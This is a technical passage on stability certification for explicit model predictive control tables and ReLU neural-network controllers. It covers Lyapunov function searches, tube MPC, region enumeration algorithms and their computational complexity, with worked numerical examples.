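In the repaired example, the optimal cost at $x = 4/9$ is about 2.31. The first step costs 1.20 and leads to $x = 1/3$. From there, the shifted plan applies the single input $-3 \times 1/3 = -1$, which costs 1.11, exactly the remainder of the original 2.31. The optimal input at $x = 1/3$ is slightly smaller in magnitude and costs 1.02.

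The last column of the table above shows that $V$ has a different quadratic formula in each region. This holds for every table of this kind, because within a region the whole plan is an affine function of the state, and substituting it into the quadratic cost gives a quadratic function. Keeping the full plans while computing the table therefore also gives a piecewise-quadratic Lyapunov function.

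The proof requires each new plan to have an objective value no higher than that of the previous plan after shifting, but the plans need not be optimal. An online optimiser can therefore stop early and keep the guarantee if it starts from the shifted plan and only improves on it. The requirement on objective values is harder to meet with simplified tables. With input blocking, for example, shifting a plan of the form $(a,a,b,b)$ gives $(a,b,b,c)$, which no longer fits the pattern, so the usual proof does not apply. A network that outputs only the next input has no plan to shift.

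### Stable without the conditions

The first hand-solved controller, for the plant $x^+ = x + u$, does not meet the terminal conditions. Its terminal cost is $x^2$ and each step costs $x^2 + u^2$, so the inequality would read

$$(x+u)^2 \le x^2 - x^2 - u^2 = -u^2,$$

which no input satisfies unless $x$ is already zero. The terminal weight of 1 is too small. It would have to be at least $(1+\sqrt5)/2$, or about 1.62.

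The closed loop is stable all the same, as $|x|$ has already shown. Using $V = x^2$ in all three regions proves it too:

| Region | Next state | Change in $x^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x < -2$ | $x+1$ | $2x+1$, which is below $-3$ |
| $-2 \le x \le 2$ | $x/2$ | $-3x^2/4$ |
| $x > 2$ | $x-1$ | $1-2x$, which is below $-3$ |

The terminal conditions are thus sufficient for stability but not necessary. The optimal cost still works as a Lyapunov function here. In the middle region it falls by $1.125x^2$ per step, slightly less than the $1.25x^2$ that the shifted-plan argument would guarantee.

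Designers have reasons to leave the conditions out. A terminal constraint shrinks the set of states that the controller can handle and tends to enlarge the table. A long horizon restores the lost states but enlarges the table further. In *A Survey on Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems*, Biswas, Grieder and colleagues (2005) studied controllers that keep the table small by using short horizons, with only invariance built in. Engineers have to check afterwards whether such a controller is stable.

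### Checking the table region by region

In region $\Omega_i$ the input is $F_i x + f_i$, so the closed loop follows the affine rule

$$x^+ = A_i x + g_i, \qquad A_i = A + BF_i, \quad g_i = Bf_i .$$

Before looking for a Lyapunov function, engineers need to know that the state stays within the regions the table covers. To compute an invariant set, they can keep only the states in each region whose successors lie in the current set, then repeat this with the remaining states until no more are removed. Every step involves only polyhedra because the rule in each region is affine. For the repaired tripling plant, a single pass confirms that the interval from $-4/9$ to $4/9$ is invariant.

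The elimination does not always finish. With the original, unstable controller for the tripling plant, the state grows by half at every step near zero. Starting from $|x| \le 0.6$, the first pass leaves $|x| \le 0.4$, the next $|x| \le 0.27$, and so on without end. Biswas and colleagues avoid this by adding a constraint to the optimisation that requires the state after the first step to lie in the largest set where permitted inputs can always keep the plant.

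If one formula for $V$ applies to the whole table, as $x^2$ did above, there is one condition to check per region. If $V$ has a separate formula in each region, each condition compares the formula where a step starts with the formula where it ends, so there is one condition for every ordered pair of regions that a step can connect. The hand-solved controller has nine ordered pairs, but a step can connect only five of them. From $x > 2$ or $x < -2$, the state can stay in its region or enter the middle one, and from the middle it can only stay.

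Deciding whether region $i$ can lead to region $j$ takes one linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear cost and linear constraints. A table with $R$ regions has $R^2$ pairs, or 190,969 for the 437-region double integrator and about 6.4 million for the 2,528-region helicopter. Biswas and colleagues recommend first drawing a box around each region and another around the set of its successors. If the box around region $i$'s successors does not overlap the box around region $j$, then $i$ cannot lead to $j$. The number of linear programs needed to compute the boxes is proportional to $R$ times the number of states, and is about 3,500 for the 437-region table.

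Few pairs pass this screening. The tables in the study had 9 to 201 regions and 9 to 515 transitions, whereas 201 regions form 40,401 pairs. Computing time depended on the number of regions and even more on the number of transitions.

### Searching for a piecewise-quadratic Lyapunov function

A quadratic function is nonnegative everywhere exactly when a certain symmetric matrix of its coefficients has no negative eigenvalue. If the matrix entries are affine functions of unknowns, this requirement is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), and standard solvers can search for values of the unknowns that satisfy many LMIs at once. Here the unknowns are the coefficients of $V$ in each region.

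One obstacle is that $V$ only has to fall where each rule applies, but an LMI covers the whole space. In the hand-solved controller, the rule for $x > 2$ is $x^+ = x - 1$. At $x = 0$ this rule would raise $x^2$ from 0 to 1, so no LMI could confirm that $x^2$ falls under it everywhere. But the controller never uses the rule at $x = 0$, and a method called the S-procedure makes use of this fact. Restrict attention to states between $-10$ and $10$. For $2 \le x \le 10$ the fall in $x^2$ is $2x - 1$, and multiplying out confirms that

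$$2x - 1 = \tfrac16 (x-2)(10-x) + \tfrac16 x^2 + \tfrac73 .$$

Inside the region, both factors of the first term are nonnegative, so the fall is at least $x^2/6$. Outside the region, the product is negative, so the equation implies nothing about the fall, as intended. The solver has to find multipliers such as the $1/6$ in front of the product.

In general, let $\Omega_{ij}$ be the set of states in region $i$ whose successors lie in region $j$, and let $h_{ij}(x) \ge 0$ be the list of inequalities that define it. The solver looks for coefficients of the functions $V_i$, a small $\rho > 0$ and matrices $M_{ij}$ with nonnegative entries such that, for all $x$,

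$$V_i(x) - V_j(A_i x + g_i) - \rho\, x^\top x - h_{ij}(x)^\top M_{ij}\, h_{ij}(x) \ge 0 .$$

Similar inequalities keep each $V_i$ positive in its own region. A set $\Omega_{ij}$ defined by eight inequalities can require as many as 36 multipliers, so a few hundred transitions can produce more than ten thousand unknowns.

In *Computation of Piecewise Quadratic Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems*, Johansson and Rantzer (1996) developed this approach for continuous-time systems that switch between several affine rules. One of their examples has two states and two linear rules, one for $x_1 < 0$ and one for $x_1 \ge 0$. Two quadratic functions that agree along the line $x_1 = 0$ prove the system stable, but no single quadratic function does. They confirmed that no single function works by solving a companion problem that has a solution only if no such function exists.

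The functions have to agree on the boundary between regions because a continuous trajectory crosses it, and a jump in $V$ there could cancel the earlier fall. In discrete time, the state steps from one region to another without stopping on the boundary. *Analysis of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine and Hybrid Systems* (Ferrari-Trecate, Cuzzola and colleagues, 2002) showed that $V$ may therefore be discontinuous, which gives the solver more functions to choose from.

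The Lyapunov function can also be piecewise affine. An affine inequality holds throughout a bounded polyhedron if it holds at the corners, so the search becomes a single linear program that needs no multipliers. The program finds a suitable function with one affine piece per region if one exists. If none exists, a function with more pieces might still work. Listing the corners also takes time.

### Why a failed search proves nothing

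A search for a Lyapunov function can fail because the closed loop is unstable. It can also fail because the loop is stable but has no Lyapunov function of the chosen form, because the multipliers are too crude to confirm one that exists, or because the solver has numerical problems. The solver's output does not distinguish between these causes.

Biswas and colleagues tried several methods of proving stability on one unstable plant with two states and one input. With a horizon of one step, every method failed, as it should have, because in simulation the state converged from nearby starting points but settled into an endless cycle from more distant ones. With a horizon of three, the simulated trajectories converged, but every method still failed. With a horizon of five, there was no common quadratic function, but they found a piecewise-quadratic one, which proved the loop stable.

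They also ran the methods on controllers for 300 random plants. The table covers two of the groups and counts only loops whose simulated trajectories converged. The first group contains two-state plants that themselves switch between four affine rules, and the second contains unstable linear plants with three states. Times are averages for the first group and include preparation.

| Form of Lyapunov function | Switching plants certified | Linear plants certified | Time |
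|---|---|---|---|
| One quadratic | 14 of 45 | 43 of 50 | 3.0 s |
| Piecewise affine | 42 of 45 | not reported | 8.6 s |
| Piecewise quadratic | 43 of 45 | 50 of 50 | 16.3 s |
| One polynomial of degree four | 19 of 45 | 50 of 50 | 1.3 s |
| Piecewise polynomial of degree four | 36 of 45 | 13 of 50 | 75.3 s |

In theory, the piecewise polynomial search in the last row should succeed wherever the piecewise-quadratic search does, because polynomials of degree four include all quadratic functions. It certified only 13 of the 50 linear plants because the larger optimisation problems caused numerical errors. Replacing each region by the smallest ellipsoid around it shrinks the problems by leaving a single multiplier per condition, but it made Lyapunov functions much harder to find and saved no time.

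Together, the methods found certificates for more than 99% of the linear plants whose trajectories converged and just over 90% of the switching plants. But the tables were small, with at most 201 regions and three states, because the polynomial methods were too slow to try on larger ones.

### What the guarantee assumes

The shifted-plan proof depends on the plant arriving exactly at the predicted state $x_1^*$. This requires a correct linear model, no disturbances, exact knowledge of the state, and exact arithmetic. Certificates found afterwards depend on the same assumptions because they use the same model.

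Suppose that the real plant in the repaired tripling example multiplies its state by 3.3 instead of 3. The table still has an entry for $x = 4/9$, but the full input now takes the state to $0.467$, where the table has no entry. No other controller could have recovered the plant from $4/9$ either, because with a factor of 3.3 recovery is impossible from about $0.435$ upwards.

Disturbances have a similar effect. If a disturbance $w$ is added to the next state, the table tolerates any $w$ up to $1/9$ in size, because the next state never exceeds $1/3$ without it. A disturbance of $0.2$ when the state is $4/9$ takes it to $0.533$, and from there it grows whatever the controller does. So the design has some margin, but the terminal conditions don't specify how much.

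Errors in the measured state affect the input through the controller's formula. In the middle region, a sensor error of $0.05$ changes the input by $0.14$, which also changes the next state. Rounding in the processor adds a much smaller error of the same kind. Solvers also return approximate answers, so a certificate needs a separate check. For quadratic functions, computing some eigenvalues afterwards is enough, but Biswas and colleagues found higher-degree polynomials much harder to verify.

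### Planning with room for disturbances

Robust MPC assumes a known bound on the disturbance rather than no disturbance. The most direct version requires each plan to respect the constraints under every possible sequence of disturbances. For a linear plant, it is enough to consider sequences of corners of the disturbance set, but the number of these sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the set is a rectangle, which has four corners, ten steps give $4^{10}$ sequences, more than a million.

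A fixed list of inputs also handles disturbances poorly, because the plan cannot correct for them. With disturbances of up to $0.1$, the predicted state of the tripling plant is uncertain by $0.1$ after one step, by $0.4$ after two and by $1.3$ after three, which is larger than the whole range of states from which the plant can recover.

Tube MPC solves both problems by separating the plan from the corrections. The controller plans for a nominal state $\bar x$ that follows the model without disturbances, and applies

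$$u = \bar u + K(x - \bar x),$$

where $\bar u$ is the planned input and the matrix $K$ is fixed in advance. The error $e = x - \bar x$ then follows

$$e^+ = (A+BK)\,e + w .$$

This equation does not involve the plan. If $K$ makes $A + BK$ stable, there is a bounded set $S$ that the error never leaves once inside, for any disturbances within their bound. The real state therefore stays in a tube, a copy of $S$ that moves with the nominal state. The planner tightens the limits so that $\bar x$ plus any error in $S$ respects the original state limits and $\bar u$ plus any correction respects the original input limits. The nominal plant has no disturbances, so the shifted-plan proof applies to it unchanged. The nominal state converges to the target, so the real state converges to the set $S$ around the target.

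For the tripling plant with disturbances of up to $0.1$, take $K = -3$. Then $A + BK = 0$, the error at each step is the latest disturbance, and $S$ is the interval from $-0.1$ to $0.1$. Corrections can use up to $0.3$ of the input, which leaves $0.7$ for the plan. That is enough to bring back nominal states up to almost $0.35$, and so real states up to almost $0.45$. No controller could do better, because beyond $0.45$ the disturbance can push the state outward even with full input. In general, though, a fixed $K$ gives up some range that a more elaborate policy would keep.

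The planning problem is still a quadratic program with no extra copies of the constraints, so engineers can tabulate it with the same algorithms. The set $S$ is often hard to compute exactly, but a slightly larger set can be used instead, which requires tighter limits.

Other errors fit into the same scheme if they can be bounded. When the plant's factor is 3.3 and the model's is 3, the difference acts as a disturbance of $0.3x$, which is at most $0.135$ for states up to $0.45$. An error in the input also acts as a disturbance, including the error a neural network makes when it imitates the controller. But correcting all these errors uses the same limited input. For the tripling plant, correcting a total disturbance of $1/3$ takes the entire input and leaves none for the planner.

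## Can the regions of a neural network controller be listed in the same way?

Engineers can test the stability of any piecewise-affine controller region by region, as they do with explicit MPC tables, if they can first list its regions. Several programs now list the regions of ReLU networks, moving from one region to the next much as algorithms do when they build an explicit MPC table. These programs work well for networks with few inputs. But a network's number of regions depends little on how much memory it occupies, and a network that takes up a hundredth of a table's memory may have more regions than the table.

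### Writing a table as a network

The hand-solved controller for the plant $x^+ = x + u$ already has one form with two ReLU units. Another form keeps the linear feedback separate:

$$u(x) = -\tfrac{x}{2} + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2) - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-2), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(v) = \max(0,v).$$

When $x$ is above $2$ or below $-2$, one of the ReLU terms cancels any further change in $-x/2$, so each ReLU unit corresponds to one limit on the input.

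The same law is also a difference of two convex functions, which are functions whose graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points:

$$u(x) = \max\!\left(-\tfrac{x}{2},\, -1\right) - \max\!\left(0,\, -\tfrac{x}{2}-1\right).$$

Every continuous piecewise-affine function is the difference of two convex piecewise-affine functions. In *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, Karg and Lucia (2018) used this fact to prove that ReLU networks can represent any explicit MPC law exactly. They split the law for each of the plant's inputs into two convex functions and give each function its own network. A convex function with $r$ pieces is the largest of $r$ affine functions, so a network can compute it by comparing them one at a time, using one layer for each. If the plant has $n$ states, each layer needs $n+1$ units, of which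 $n$ pass the state along and one tracks the largest value so far. The state must first be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, because a ReLU unit leaves only nonnegative numbers unchanged.

With four states, each layer of these exact networks has five units and about 30 stored numbers. If the convex functions for a table of 2,317 regions had 2,317 pieces in total, their networks would take up about 540 kilobytes, roughly as much as the table. The theorem shows that networks and tables can express the same controllers, but it gives no reason to expect a network to be smaller.

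Karg and Lucia illustrated the theorem with a five-region controller for an oscillator with two states. The controller splits into two convex functions of three pieces each, so two networks with three layers of three units are enough. They found the weights by training on 1,000 sample points, stopping when the largest error fell below 0.001. This error is negligible for most purposes, but a proof about the original controller would still have to allow for it.

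### What counts as a region

The formula with two ReLU terms also contains the linear term $-x/2$. A network built only from ReLU units can produce this term as $-\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which brings the number of units to four. The two extra units switch at $x = 0$, so the network has a boundary there, although the formula for the control input is the same on both sides. The network therefore has four activation regions but only three different formulas. At exactly $x = 0$ all four units are off, so counting that point as a region gives five.

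In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six definitions of a region in use, no two of them equivalent, and traced several small errors in published papers to confusion between them. Some definitions depend on which units are on, and others only on the function the network computes. Here, an activation region without volume, such as the point $x = 0$, does not count.

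Splitting one formula over several regions does not invalidate a proof, but it adds work. MPC tables have the same redundancy. The nine-region example from 2000, for instance, contains only five formulas for the applied input. According to *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), however, most activation regions have different formulas for most choices of weights, so the two ways of counting give similar numbers.

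### Small networks that imitate large tables

To save memory, Karg and Lucia gave up exactness. They solved the MPC problem at many states and trained small networks to reproduce the answers. One of their two plants is a pair of masses joined to each other and to two walls by springs, with a force acting on one mass. The other is an inverted pendulum on a cart. Both have four states and one input. The table below compares the controllers over 10,000 simulated runs for each plant.

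| Plant | Controller | Memory | Extra settling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masses | MPC table, 2,317 regions | 691.9 kB | – |
| Masses | Network, 6 layers of 6 units | 1.93 kB | 1.5% |
| Masses | Network, 1 layer of 43 units | 2.02 kB | 12.5% |
| Masses | Polynomial of degree 3 | 2.00 kB | 40.7% |
| Pendulum | MPC table, 1,638 regions | 444.7 kB | – |
| Pendulum | Network, 6 layers of 10 units | 4.77 kB | 3.8% |
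| Pendulum | Network, 1 layer of 120 units | 5.63 kB | 6.0% |
| Pendulum | Polynomial of degree 3 | 2.00 kB | 127.6% |

The deep networks are about 360 and 93 times smaller than the tables, even though the table sizes count each shared boundary and each repeated formula only once. The network for the masses consists of 247 numbers. A table needs separate numbers for each distinct formula, while every weight in a deep network affects the output in many regions.

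However, average settling time doesn't show whether the network violates constraints that the table would have satisfied. Such violations do happen, and Karg and Lucia use statistical tests to estimate how often.

### How many regions a network could have

Karg and Lucia's reason for choosing deep networks was that the possible number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. Montúfar and colleagues proved this in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014). For a network with $n$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers of $M \ge n$ units each, the largest possible number of regions is at least

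$$\lfloor M/n \rfloor^{\,n(L-1)} \; \sum_{j=0}^{n} \binom{M}{j},$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The idea is to choose weights that make each layer fold the input space onto itself, like a sheet of paper. A boundary drawn by a later layer then appears in every fold.

The pendulum network has four inputs and six layers of ten units. Since $10/4$ rounds down to 2, each of the first five layers can produce $2^4 = 16$ folds, which makes $16^5 = 1{,}048{,}576$ in all. The last layer divides each fold into $1 + 10 + 45 + 120 + 210 = 386$ regions. Some network of this shape therefore has at least 404,750,336 regions. (Karg and Lucia print the formula with the number of layers where the width of the last layer should be, which would give about 60 million.)

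This figure describes what the best choice of weights could achieve, and the trained pendulum network may have far fewer regions. The formula is even less informative for the masses. Their network has only six units per layer, so $6/4$ rounds down to 1 and the guaranteed number is just 57. Yet that network imitates a table of 2,317 regions well, so the formula cannot explain why the compression works.

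### How many regions networks usually have

In a network with a single hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a flat boundary. $N$ such boundaries in general position divide an $n$-dimensional space into $\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{N}{i}$ regions, or about $N^n/n!$ when $N$ is much larger than $n$. In deeper networks, the boundaries bend where they meet those of earlier layers, which creates the folds.

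Hanin and Rolnick proved that folding on this scale is very unusual in networks with random weights. Under mild conditions, these networks have on average at most $(TN)^n/n!$ activation regions per unit of volume, where $N$ is the total number of units and the constant $T$ depends on how the weights are distributed. The number of layers does not appear in this bound. To create many more regions, a unit would have to switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves along a line, which requires very steep or very well coordinated slopes. Random weights rarely produce such slopes, and training does not seem to produce them either.

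They tested this by training networks on images of handwritten digits and counting the regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space. The networks began with about $N^2/2$ regions per slice, as the formula predicts for two dimensions, and the number changed little over 20 passes through the data. It also stayed roughly level when they trained networks to memorise random data, where extra regions should have helped.

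The rough estimate $N^n/n!$ gives about 540,000 regions for the pendulum network, which has 60 units, and about 70,000 for the masses network, which has 36. These are about 330 and 30 times the numbers of regions in the tables the networks imitate. The figures are estimates for typical networks, not counts of these two, and they cover the whole state space, while each table covers only the states for which the MPC problem has a solution. Even so, replacing a table with a small network could easily make region-by-region proofs harder.

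Networks trained by reinforcement learning follow a similar pattern. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) trained controllers with 18 network shapes, of 32 to 192 units, to move simulated robots. The controller for one robot, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, has 17 inputs. A single layer of 64 units would divide that input space into about $2 \times 10^{15}$ regions, too many to list. Cohan and colleagues instead counted the regions that the robot's state passes through as it moves.

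They had expected training to pack more regions into the parts of the state space that the robot visits often, where fine control would be most useful. But the number of regions along the finished controller's path rose by only about 50% during training, and paths produced by random actions crossed regions about as densely. The density depended mainly on the number of units and only slightly on depth. In an MPC table, by contrast, the boundaries lie where the optimal plan meets or leaves a limit.

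Networks that Cohan and colleagues trained to imitate a finished controller had markedly fewer regions along their paths, and the density did not rise during training. They suspect that the order of the training data or the initial weights matter. The experiment covered one robot, but if the result holds more widely, the regions of a network trained to imitate an MPC controller would be easier to list than those of a network trained by reinforcement learning.

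More recent work also finds that networks use only some of the regions they could have. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) counts regions exactly along straight lines through the input space. With three layers of 64 units, a line could cross up to $65^3 = 274{,}625$ regions, but the networks use fewer of their possible regions as the task becomes more complex. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that many regions in trained networks are locally redundant because their formulas are much like those of their neighbours. It also notes that training options change the number of regions. Engineers may therefore be able to train networks that do the same job with fewer regions.

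### Crossing from one region to the next

The four-unit network above is small enough to enumerate by hand. Start at $x = 1$ and evaluate the network. Only the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is on. This pattern gives one inequality per unit:

| Unit | State | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | on | $x \ge 0$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ | off | $x \ge 0$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ | off | $x \le 2$ |
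| $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-2)$ | off | $x \ge -2$ |

One inequality is a duplicate and the last is redundant, so the region runs from 0 to 2. Its formula, $-x/2$, follows from the weights of the one unit that is on.

At $x = 2$ the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ turns on, which gives the pattern of the neighbouring region. At $x = 0$ two units change at once. A program that turned off only $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ would get a pattern with every unit off, which occurs only at the point $x = 0$. Explicit MPC has the same difficulty when crossing a boundary swaps one active constraint for another.

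Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, turned this procedure into an algorithm for networks of any depth and likened it to the methods of explicit MPC. In a deep network, the inequality for a unit depends on which units in earlier layers are on, but once the whole on/off pattern is fixed, every inequality is linear in the network's input. The algorithm removes duplicate inequalities, then solves a linear program for each remaining one to check whether it is redundant. A quick test first, using a box around the region, can remove up to 90% of the redundant inequalities.

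Vincent and Schwager proved a rule for finding the pattern on the other side of a facet. A unit can change only if its boundary lies along that facet or its input is zero throughout the region. Since every region connects to every other through a chain of facets, applying the rule at each facet of each new region finds them all. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. In practice, a program has to determine whether two nearly identical boundaries are the same, and a mistake could leave regions out of the list.

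Other programs start with the whole domain and cut it along the boundary of one unit after another, layer by layer. *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision* (2023) cuts the edges of regions rather than the regions themselves, which avoids repeating work that neighbouring regions share. This method runs fast on graphics processors, but Yarbrough and colleagues point out that it produces the corners of each region, while their stability checks need the inequalities that define it.

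With marching, each region is complete as soon as the program finds it. Vincent and Schwager used this on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that warn unmanned aircraft of collisions, each with five inputs and 300 units. They tested whether four of the networks ever advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Two did, and the program found a violation in each within 0.01 seconds, while a competing exact method that works layer by layer took 5 to 7 seconds. For the other two, the program had to finish its search, and it took about twice as long as the layer-by-layer method.

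### How far enumeration gets

In another of Vincent and Schwager's examples, a network with two inputs and two layers of 20 units models an oscillator over a tenth of a second. It has 248 regions, compared with the $N^2/2$ estimate of 800. To see where the state goes over ten time steps, they joined ten copies of the network end to end, which raised the count to 33,946. Working through all of these regions took 16 minutes. But they could show that the set of states they were looking for was connected, so the program only had to search outward through that set. This took one minute and visited 2,735 regions.

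Their largest example is an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. They combined three networks into one: a model of the camera's view, the controller, and a model of how the aircraft moves. The combined network has only two inputs, the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading, but it has 93,298 regions, and listing them took 44 hours. They then solved a small set of linear equations for each region and found all three states at which the aircraft would stay put. Two are stable, so where the aircraft settles depends on where it starts. A few simulated runs might never have revealed this. These results hold for the real aircraft only as far as the learned models are accurate.

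Even a complete list may be too long to use. The Lyapunov searches developed for MPC tables first determine which regions can lead to which others, and 93,298 regions form 8.7 billion ordered pairs. Vincent and Schwager estimated that searching for a piecewise-affine Lyapunov function would mean solving a linear program with about 400,000 variables. They instead started from a small set around each stable state and worked backwards in time. In a smaller example, they passed the 217 regions of a learned pendulum model to MPT3, a recent version of the toolbox that engineers use for explicit MPC. MPT3 took ten hours to compute a set of states that the pendulum can always be kept inside using permitted inputs.

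Some proofs need only a fraction of the regions. A barrier function is positive inside a set of safe states, zero on its boundary and negative outside. It serves as a certificate if the controller can always keep the state from crossing the boundary. When a ReLU network represents the barrier function, this condition needs to be checked only in the regions that touch the boundary. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, search along a line from a safe state to an unsafe one to find a first such region. From there, their program flips one unit at a time between active and inactive, and uses linear programs to keep only the neighbours that also touch the boundary. If the boundary consists of several separate pieces, the search has to start again on each, which requires knowing that the other pieces exist.

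| Network | Inputs | Regions listed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, ten steps (Vincent and Schwager) | 2 | 33,946 | 16 min |
| Taxiing aircraft (Vincent and Schwager) | 2 | 93,298 | 44 h |
| Obstacle avoidance, 1 layer of 128 (Zhang and colleagues) | 3 | 5,778 on boundary | 20.6 s |
| Spacecraft rendezvous, 4 layers of 8 (Zhang and colleagues) | 6 | 4,918 on boundary | 60.1 s |
| Eight-state benchmark, 4 layers of 16 (Zhang and colleagues) | 8 | 3,984 on boundary | 22.4 s |

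The times for the barrier functions include the time spent checking the safety conditions. They were measured on different computers from the other times, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

The number of units in a network poorly predicts how hard it is to check. Zhang and colleagues tested a barrier function with two inputs and two layers of 512 units. It had 15 regions on its boundary, and the whole check took 3.3 seconds. A barrier function for the spacecraft, with six inputs and two layers of eight units, had 2,200 boundary regions. In otherwise similar training runs, widening those layers from 8 to 16 units raised the count about 74-fold, from 2,753 to 204,175.

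To reduce the number of regions, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty during training that discourages nearby points on the boundary from having different patterns of active units. For the spacecraft network with four layers, the strongest penalty cut the number of boundary regions from 6,371 to 627, and the barrier function still covered the same share of the safe states. For the wider network with two layers of 16 units, checking timed out without the penalty, and the strongest penalty reduced the count to 13,930. Input blocking similarly shrinks an MPC table, but it restricts the plans the controller can make, whereas the penalty seems to have removed mostly unnecessary regions.

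The newest gains in speed come from parallel computing. Yarbrough and colleagues observed that within each region of the first layer, the boundaries of the second layer are flat, so one processor can divide that region without information about the other regions. The same holds for every later layer. Their program, Hyperlyve, lists regions more than 150 times as fast as competing tools. It also handles points where unusually many boundaries meet, whereas many programs are written as if such points did not exist. They matter for certification because a ReLU network used as a Lyapunov function has to be zero at the target and positive all around it, so many of its boundaries meet there.

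### Why no program can be fast on every network

Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting the regions of a network exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. A fast algorithm for this could also be used to quickly count the solutions of every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and hardly anyone believes that such an algorithm exists.

Deciding whether a network with two hidden layers computes anything more complicated than a single affine function is already NP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula with $n$ true-or-false variables into a network with $n$ inputs. Each corner of an $n$-dimensional cube represents one assignment of true or false to the variables. The network's output is zero everywhere except in a tiny box around each corner that makes the formula true. If no assignment makes it true, the output is zero throughout and there is one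 region; otherwise there are more. Counting the regions is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether any assignment makes the formula true. For deeper networks, even estimating the count roughly is intractable in general.

It follows that checking whether two networks compute the same function is also hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. Yarbrough and colleagues add that deciding whether a ReLU network is a valid Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems for which a single counterexample proves the answer is "no".

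These theorems describe the worst case, and nobody would train a controller to encode a logic problem. The difficulty also comes mainly from the number of inputs. Under a standard assumption about logical formulas, the time needed to count the linear regions of a network with two or more hidden layers grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case. Controllers with two or three inputs can therefore still be manageable, as the examples above show.

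*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) recommends listing regions by marching outwards from a given input, since many regions are extremely rare or lie far outside the normal operating range. This is sensible for understanding a controller's usual behaviour. But a proof has to cover every region that intersects the set of states it is about, even those the system rarely visits, so it can leave out only regions that lie entirely outside that set.

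### What a region means

A row of an MPC table comes with an explanation. In the two-step version of the hand-solved controller, the plan in the region from $5/3$ to $3$ is to push as hard as possible now and ease off at the next step. The row's multiplier, $3x - 5$, measures how much loosening the limit slightly would improve the objective at each state. An engineer can compare the plan and the multiplier with what the machine should do, and consider whether a stronger motor would be worth the money.

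An activation region of a trained network has an equally exact description, but that description only lists which units are on and which are off, and the list doesn't correspond to any limit or plan. Retraining the same network from different starting weights would produce different regions, even if the controller behaved almost identically.

A few boundaries do keep their meaning. Karg and Lucia clip their networks' output to the actuator's allowed range, which two ReLU units can do. Those units show whether the input is at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, just as the units in the hand-built network do. The regions within the unclipped part still have no such meaning.

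A proof does not depend on knowing which limits are active in a region, because the formula there is exact either way and a computer can check it. That knowledge helps when a check fails. With an MPC table, the engineer can reconsider the limits that are active in the failing region, or lengthen the horizon. A network gives the engineer a state at which the check fails but little indication of why. Yarbrough and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, add such states to the training data of their certificate networks and retrain. Retraining changes the weights throughout the network, so the program has to list and check the regions again.

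## Can a network be certified by comparing it with the MPC it imitates?

When a network imitates an MPC controller already proven stable, engineers can measure how far the two controllers differ and show that the MPC's stability proof has enough margin to cover the difference, instead of proving the network's stability from scratch. A mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1, can find the largest difference over all states without listing the regions of either controller. This works for linear plants with up to eight states and networks with up to about a hundred units, although the solver may run for many minutes and sometimes doesn't finish.

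### What a small error guarantees

The hand-solved controller for the plant $x^+ = x + u$ applies $-x/2$ when $|x| \le 2$ and full input beyond that. If a network's output differs from the controller's by an error $e(x)$, the next state under the network is $x/2 + e(x)$ when $|x| \le 2$.

If the error is never larger than 0.1, then $|x^+| \le |x|/2 + 0.1$, so the part of $|x|$ above 0.2 at least halves at every step. Outside the middle region, the state moves inward by at least 0.9 per step. Every trajectory therefore converges to the interval $|x| \le 0.2$, but may get no closer to zero. For example, with a constant error of 0.1, the network outputs $-0.1 + 0.1 = 0$ at $x = 0.2$, so the state stays there.

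Convergence to zero requires an error that vanishes at zero and grows slowly around it. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of the error is its steepest slope, the largest ratio between a change in $e$ and the change in $x$ that causes it. If $e(0) = 0$, then $|e(x)| \le L|x|$ and

$$|x^+| \le \left(\tfrac12 + L\right)|x| ,$$

so any $L$ below $1/2$ brings the state to zero from anywhere in the middle region. At $L = 1/2$ the guarantee fails, because the error $e(x) = x/2$ would cancel the feedback completely. From outside the middle region, any error bound below 1 is enough to bring the state in.

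A small error with a steep slope can still keep the state from settling at the target. Suppose the error rises from zero with slope 0.6 until it reaches 0.006 and then stays level, with a mirror image for negative states. Close to zero, the next state is $1.1x$, so the state moves away from the target and settles at 0.012 or $-0.012$. Ordinary training penalises the size of errors but not their slope, so it does little to prevent this.

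### Encoding both controllers with 0-1 variables

Let $a$ be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU unit, and suppose that $a$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $h$. The unit's output $y = \max(0,a)$ satisfies four linear inequalities with one variable $\beta$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge a, \qquad y \le h\beta, \qquad y \le a - l(1-\beta).$$

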